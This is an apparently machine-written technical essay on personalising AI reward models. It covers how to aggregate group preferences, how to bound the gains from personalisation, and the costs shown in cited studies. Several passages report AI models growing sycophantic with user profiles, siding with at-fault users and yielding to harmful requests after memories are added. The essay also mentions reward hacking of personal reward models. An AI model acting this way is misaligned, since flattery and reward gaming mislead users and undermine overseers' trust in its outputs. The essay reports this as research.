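| 1 | +0.08 | A |
| 3 | +0.12 | A |
| 9 | +0.01 | A |
| 10 | −0.01 | B |
| 20 | −0.16 | B |

A single repeat is enough to estimate lasting disagreement but may be far from enough to find the best average response. Aiyer and Shao reduce the number of answers needed by randomly choosing how many to use from each person and giving more weight to the rare long series. Their method needs only a constant number of answers per person on average, between 1 and 2.24 in one synthetic test, but a few people still have to answer many times.

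People would remember a comparison they had seen ten times, so analysts would have to rely partly on each person's answers to different questions.

### Average, majority or worst-off group

Even with everyone's reward function known, developers would have to decide how to combine them. Suppose two groups give three responses the following rewards:

| Response | 65% group | 35% group | Average | Lower of the two |
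|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1.40 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 |

B has the highest average. A majority prefers A to either alternative. C is best for whichever group does worst.

One argument for the average is that it takes strength of preference into account, as the Pell Grant example seems to require. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* also proves that, among rules that combine people's rewards for each response separately, only a weighted sum gives the same ranking for every set of reward functions consistent with people's choices. Equal weights are the natural default, though the paper acknowledges that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. The main objections are that the average needs a common scale and can't be worked out from anonymous data alone. It also gives a few people with extreme preferences a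 lot of power, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

Following the majority on each pair avoids the scale problem and limits how much anyone can gain by exaggerating. Anonymous choices are enough to estimate how often people choose each response. But a bare majority with a slight preference can override a large minority that cares a lot, and majorities can be inconsistent. If equal groups rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

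No reward model can represent majority preferences that contain a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that when there is no cycle, some response beats every other by majority. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. That can't be true in general, because if annotators ranked three responses at random, the chance of a cycle would level off at about 9%.

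Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue for helping the worst-off group. Their method fits several reward models by repeatedly assigning each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, then refitting. It then trains the assistant to raise the lowest group's reward. Their evidence comes from annotators simulated by GPT-4. When two opposing groups were equally large, a pooled model correctly predicted 70% of one group's choices. When the other group was ten times as large, the pooled model predicted only 42% of the smaller group's choices, which is worse than guessing.

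On the same preferences, GPT-4 used the smaller group's standards to compare each trained assistant with the original. It judged the assistant trained with the paper's method better 60% of the time, and the one trained on the pooled ten-to-one data better 45% of the time. The larger group did about as well under either method, so helping the smaller group did not noticeably hurt the larger one in this test.

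The main objection is that choices don't determine which group is worst off. Adding 3 to all of the 35% group's rewards in the table changes none of its choices, but the worst-off rule then selects A instead of C. Developers can set a baseline by measuring each group's reward as a share of the range between its worst and best responses, and the rule then selects C again. Using that measure is a decision about fairness, which the data don't settle. The rule also gives a group of 1% as much weight as a group of 99%, so a small cluster of careless annotators could determine the result.

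### Spread that leaves the pooled ranking intact

If annotators all rank the responses the same way and differ only in how strongly they prefer one to another, a pooled model that fits a separate score for each response preserves their ranking. Of any two responses, every annotator is more likely to choose the better one over any third response, so the better one has the higher Borda count.

People can also disagree without distorting the pooled model's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the model ranks responses by their average reward if people's deviations from that average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each. This condition fits idiosyncratic tastes that affect every response equally, but not the Pell Grant example, where people differ much more about one response than about the others.

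A weaker condition is that deviations are symmetric, so for every group that likes something more than average, an equally large group likes it less by the same amount. Aouad and colleagues prove that the response with the higher average reward then wins most of the recorded choices. But standard fitting can still get the ranking wrong.

For example, suppose half of all people have weights of (1, 2) on detail and warmth, and half have weights of (1, −1). The average is (1, 0.5), so warmth should count half as much as detail. With independent, normally distributed features, the influence factors reduce the pooled model's ratio of warmth to detail to 0.31. Suppose one response is 1 unit warmer than another but 0.4 units less detailed. Its average reward is 0.1 higher, and people choose it 51.5% of the time, but the pooled model ranks it lower.

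As a remedy, Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which looks for the reward function that predicts the most choices correctly, instead of the one that makes the choices most probable. They tested it on 200 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini from real people's survey answers. Standard fitting ranked about 13% of pairs differently from the average reward, compared with less than 8% for the sign estimator. The simulated preferences weren't perfectly symmetric, so the method doesn't seem to depend on exact symmetry.

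A shared favourite also protects the average reward, whatever people think of the other responses. Brodkey and colleagues define a shortfall as the reward people would get if each received their favourite response, minus the reward from the best single response for everyone. If this shortfall is small, Nash learning loses little. With β = 5 and unlimited data, the loss is at most 1.53 times the shortfall. In the example with the special response, the shortfall is 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08, so the loss can't exceed 0.12, which is exactly the loss from missing that response.

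Personalisation can help a lot even when pooling leaves the ranking intact, for example when a population splits evenly into two camps with firm opposing preferences.

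## Deciding whether to personalise

Before building anything, a developer can estimate how much personalisation could help. This requires retesting annotators, measuring a pooled model's accuracy, and counting how often annotators disagree with each other.

### The room for improvement

Dong and colleagues bound the room for personalisation. The lower bound is the pooled model's accuracy, which a developer gets without knowing who is asking. The upper bound is people's self-consistency, because no model can reliably predict choices that people wouldn't repeat.

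The agreement rate from a retest is only a rough version of the upper bound. Suppose people contradict themselves on 20% of repeated questions. Write q for the probability that a person departs from their usual answer to a question, which is at most 0.5. The best any model can do is predict the usual answer, and it will be right with probability 1 − q. Two independent answers differ with probability 2q(1 − q), and this has to average 0.20. The best possible accuracy then depends on where the inconsistency lies:

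- If everyone is equally unsure about every question, q is (1 − √0.6)/2, or 0.113, and the best accuracy is 88.7%.
- If people toss a coin on 40% of questions and never waver on the rest, the best accuracy is 60% plus half of 40%, or 80%.

No other pattern falls outside this range. For q up to 0.5, 2q(1 − q) is never smaller than q, so the average q can't exceed 0.20. And because 2q(1 − q) rises more and more slowly as q grows, an even spread gives the lowest average q. For any contradiction rate c,

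1 − c ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(1 − 2c)) / 2

If the pooled model's accuracy is 70%, the room for improvement is therefore between 10 and 18.7 points. Asking a third time wouldn't narrow this range, because the chance that three answers all match is 1 − 3q(1 − q), which averages 70% in both cases. Asking four times would help, since the answers would split two against two 6% of the time in the first case and 15% in the second. But few people would answer the same question four times without remembering it, so reporting both ends of the range is more practical.

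### How much of the gap is pooled-model error

Personalisation may not close all of that gap, because some of it may come from the pooled model's own mistakes. As a check, the same formula gives the range for the best possible pooled model when c is the rate at which two different people disagree. The table assumes that the actual pooled model is right 70% of the time and that people contradict themselves on 20% of repeats.

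| Two people disagree on | Best possible pooled model | Gain from a better pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| 42% of questions | 58 to 70% | None |
| 30% of questions | 70 to 81.6% | 0 to 11.6 points |
| 20% of questions | 80 to 88.7% | 10 to 18.7 points |

In the last row, people disagree with each other no more often than with themselves. There is no lasting disagreement, so personalisation would add nothing, although the room for personalisation looks as large as in the first row.

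Published gains can include this kind of error. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several personalised methods on the Reddit summaries. With 100 comparisons from each person in the training data, their pooled model predicted 64.3% of new people's choices, and the method of Cai and colleagues predicted 69.8%. Cai and colleagues had found a gain of only about one point on this dataset, over a pooled model that reached about 68%. The pooled model in *PerSPL* did no better than the pretrained reward model that supplied its embeddings (64.6%), and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.8 points across runs. Much of the 5.5-point gap therefore probably comes from a poorly trained baseline.

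### Average, personalise or ask

A single figure for the whole dataset can hide a few questions on which people have lasting disagreements. Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule for each question, based on its missing preference α and lasting disagreement τ:

1. If α is above a threshold, ask for more information or abstain.
2. Otherwise, if τ is above a threshold of its own, personalise.
3. Otherwise, treat the disagreement as noise and average it out.

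They set both thresholds to 0.15 in a simulation where the true values were either 0.02 or 0.35. I wouldn't copy 0.15 to real data, because the same τ can be worth very different amounts. By the earlier limit on the value of knowing who is asking, a τ of 0.15 could be worth up to 19 points of accuracy on an evenly split question, but at most 4 points on one that splits 90/10. A developer who wants a gain of at least g can solve that limit for τ:

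τ ≥ 4g(g + |μ|)

For a gain of 5 points, the threshold is 0.01 for an even split, 0.09 for 70/30 and 0.17 for 90/10. Personalisation can't deliver the gain below the threshold, and might not deliver it above.

The order of the steps can also lead to a poor choice. Suppose 20% of people have no preference and the rest form two equal camps with firm views. Then α is 0.2 and τ is 0.8, so following the rule means asking, even though personalisation would help 80% of people and leave the others no worse off. Asking makes more sense if the 20% found both responses unacceptable, and separate abstain buttons would show whether they did.

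Few individual questions will have enough answers for this rule. In the simulation, it worked with at most 64 repeated pairs, 64 answers with an abstain option and 512 single answers per question. The proven guarantee requires far more data, about 15,000 repeated pairs and 61,000 single answers for 95% confidence on one question whose values lie 0.1 from the thresholds. Developers should therefore apply the rule to categories of questions, such as requests for personal advice.

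### What personalisation costs

The most obvious drawback of personalising is the time people spend making comparisons. At a minute each, a hundred comparisons take over an hour and a half. Dong and colleagues found that GPO, the small transformer described earlier, predicted 83% of a new simulated person's choices after 30 comparisons, against 74% for a pooled model. Fine-tuning the pooled model on the new person's choices lowered its accuracy to between 71 and 73%, even with 300 comparisons.

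Personalising for real annotators took far more data. On the Reddit summaries, separate models trailed the pooled model by 3 points with 1,000 training samples and by 2 points with 35,000. Learning a vector for each person overtook the pooled model at 10,000 samples, and scored 68% to the pooled model's 64% at 35,000. But a pretrained reward model scored 65% without training on the summaries, so the pooled model was again a weak baseline.

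Data from one setting may not help in another, so a developer shouldn't assume that a preference learned from coding questions applies to personal advice. *Rushes* (2026), a dataset of choices in interactive stories, reports 38.9% accuracy in predicting the choices of people with a history in the same story game and 29.1% for people with a history only in other games. Always predicting the most popular choice gave 36.4% overall. These figures cover different groups of people and choices, so they don't isolate the effect of changing games.

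Xu and colleagues try to reduce the number of comparisons by having the reward model label extra responses. They estimate how likely each person is to favour a response with a given score, keep the responses with confident predictions and retrain on them. On Chatbot Arena, with 12 comparisons from each new person, this gave 81.0% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for LoRe and 78.1% for the pooled model. But the model's labels contain no new information about the person, so they could reinforce its mistakes.

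Personalisation can also damage other abilities. Dong and colleagues, who used LLaMA-2-7B for most of their experiments, report declines of up to 20% on safety and reasoning benchmarks. For this test, they fine-tuned a reward model that developers had already trained for safety and reasoning, then scored it on RewardBench. The losses were largest after training on P-SOUPS, the synthetic dataset with opposing tastes:

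| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| Pooled | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| Separate model for each person | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| One model with the person's ID in the prompt | 70% | 54% | 74% |

The separate models lost 20 points in chat, 10 in safety and 7 in reasoning. The pooled model lost more in all three, so the losses seem to come from fine-tuning on these data rather than from personalisation. The separate models lost nothing on the Reddit summaries. A developer should therefore compare a personalised model with both the original and a pooled model trained on the same choices.

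Giving an assistant a user's profile can also make its answers worse. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with and without user profiles and memories. With a profile, GPT-5.4 mentioned 34% of the options that would be useful to the person, compared with 87% without one. Its score for resisting the user's own opinions fell from 76 to 10 out of 100. Accuracy on standard maths and knowledge questions fell by up to 4.3%. A language model did much of the scoring, and human annotators agreed with about 84 to 90% of its judgements. The researchers also chose memories that would encourage a model to use them, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary use.

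Some of these problems are easier to fix than others. When Wang and colleagues told models to first consider whether they needed the profile, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant personal details rose from 16 to 91, but its coverage of useful options rose only from 31% to 39%. Removing sensitive events from the context may also help. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), this improved restraint by 5.6 points for one model and 2.0 for another. Even harmless memories can make an assistant more likely to comply with harmful requests, and *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that detailed memories are more harmful than abstract ones.

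### Differences a developer may decline to serve

A retest can show that a preference lasts, but not that an assistant should satisfy it. Someone may reliably prefer answers that agree with them, that leave out an unwelcome fact, or that help them hurt somebody else. A per-person reward model would learn these preferences as easily as a preference for short answers.

Wang and colleagues found that user profiles can strongly influence a model's responses. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on accounts of personal conflicts in which Reddit readers had judged the writer to be at fault. The model sided with the writer 67.5% of the time without a user profile, and more often with one. In another test, reversing the preference stated in a user's profile reversed 94.8% of the responses.

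A reasonable starting point is to personalise how an assistant explains things and which harmless options it suggests, but not what it presents as true or what it will help someone do to others. Cai and colleagues suggest combining personal rewards with a shared safety model that filters or constrains unsafe responses. The personal reward only chooses among responses that pass this check. The shared model also limits reward hacking, in which training exploits errors in a reward model. Cai and colleagues warn that personal reward models are more vulnerable to this because they learn from so little feedback.

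The list of exclusions should arguably be short, because a longer list gives more power to whoever writes it. Dong and colleagues point out that a small group of researchers and organisations already decides what assistants should aim for, and that personalisation could spread that power more widely. Offering religious comfort to someone who wants it harms nobody else, even if most annotators would rather not see it. The right limits also depend on the product. Wang and colleagues note that adapting to a user's mood may be welcome in a companion app but out of place in an answer to a factual question.

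### Options between one model and one per person

| Option | What it needs from each person | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A few groups | A handful of well-chosen comparisons | Ignores differences within a group |
| Flagging contested questions | Nothing in advance | Adds a question or a longer answer |
| Stated preferences | A short description or a few settings | People may describe their tastes badly |
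| A per-person reward model | Dozens to thousands of comparisons | Every model needs checking |

Fitting one model per group keeps the number of models small enough to test properly. Zhang and colleagues' P-GenRM, which writes criteria from past choices, also uses prototypes, each representing a group of similar people. Its accuracy on PRISM was 66.3% with 25 prototypes, 67.5% with 50, 67.3% with 100 and 67.2% with 125, so using more than 50 brought no benefit.

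Some comparisons reveal more than others about which group a new person belongs to. Suppose two groups are equally common, and their members choose A with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. If a new person chooses A, the probability that they belong to the first group is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. A comparison that both groups answer with the same probabilities would reveal nothing. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) applies this idea to individual past users instead of groups, updating the weight on each user after every answer and choosing the next comparison by how much it is expected to reveal.

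Flagging suits questions that divide people into firm camps. The assistant can give both responses briefly or ask which one the person wants, without keeping any record of the person. When the choice matters more, it can ask the person to make several comparisons on the spot. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) tested this with people who made 5 to 20 comparisons between candidate responses or images, and reports that the improvements found with simulated users carried over to them.

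Stated preferences are easy to collect, and people can inspect and correct them. Inferred preferences are less reliable. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), a language model inferred facts about users from their real conversations. More than half of the inferences that annotators doubted were overgeneralisations, such as deciding that someone was learning French because they once asked for a translation. In a small test, a second model flagged poorly supported inferences for revision, and the share of inferences that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

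### How well models judge personalised responses

A developer who personalises needs a way to tell whether the responses have improved. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the person wanted from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met these criteria and another that avoided them. Reward models that were given neither the criteria nor any information about the person picked the intended response at most 75.9% of the time in any of three subject areas. Gemini 3 Flash, when given the criteria, was accurate 97.8% to 99.1% of the time.

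This is good evidence that models can apply stated preferences, but it doesn't show that people's statements predict their choices, because the researchers built the responses from the criteria. Ten items from a person's history were much less useful than the criteria, and adding those items directly to the prompt lowered accuracy. Training another model to turn the history into criteria first avoided this loss and often gave higher accuracy than using no history.

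The 75.9% may overstate how well models predict individual preferences. Annotators rated the rejected responses 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale, so general quality was enough to identify some of the preferred responses. A simple classifier given only the frequencies of 150 common function words in each response was right 61 to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, but GPT-5.1 scored only 65 to 71%.

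A reward model's benchmark accuracy is also a poor predictor of the quality of the responses it helps produce. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to select responses and for training. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the results was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. With only six models, correlations of this size often arise by chance.

Human ratings of personalised responses are less encouraging. Zhang, Liu and August had five language models write personalised responses using only facts that annotators had judged relevant. People rated 54.6% of these responses no better than a generic one. The average rating for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only slightly above neutral. Language models acting as judges gave higher ratings than people did, and the best judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.37. Reward models trained on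 the human ratings reached a correlation of about 0.3.

However, the raters were three annotators, not the users themselves, and their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.33 with each other. Annotators might also see little value in a response that its intended user would like. The safest test is therefore to show people personalised and generic responses to their own questions, without saying which is which.

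### A decision for Community Alignment

The sample of 200 people that Eldagla and colleagues took from Community Alignment shows how these steps fit together.

1. **Improve the pooled model.** Adding a shared direction raised accuracy from 64.0% to 67.0%, without any information about individuals.
2. **Estimate the ceiling.** The dataset has no planned repeats, so the analyst has to borrow a rate. If self-consistency is between 68% and 80%, the ceiling lies between 68% and 88.7%. The room is then anywhere from 1 to 22 points, too wide a range to settle the matter.
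3. **Count disagreement between people.** The dataset's overlapping judgements allow this, but only a retest on the same questions would show how much of the disagreement lasts.
4. **Test the personal parts.** They didn't improve predictions, either for people in the training data or for new ones. With a single basis function, the method reversed the shared ranking in only 13 of 1,000 individual fits, so it found hardly anyone with opposite tastes overall.
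5. **Look for a difference worth serving.** The clearest one is between lists and paragraphs. It is harmless, and people can easily state it.

On this evidence, the developer should use the improved pooled model, let users choose between lists and paragraphs, and not build per-person reward models yet. The developer should next pay for a retest in which 50 people answer 20 questions again.

Suppose two people disagree on 35% of those questions. If people contradict themselves on 32% of repeats, lasting disagreement is only 0.06. Personalisation could then add at most about 3 points if all the questions are equally contested, and the developer can stop there. If they contradict themselves on only 20%, lasting disagreement is 0.30 and the limit rises to about 11 points. A more flexible model would then be worth testing, because the linear one would probably have missed real differences.
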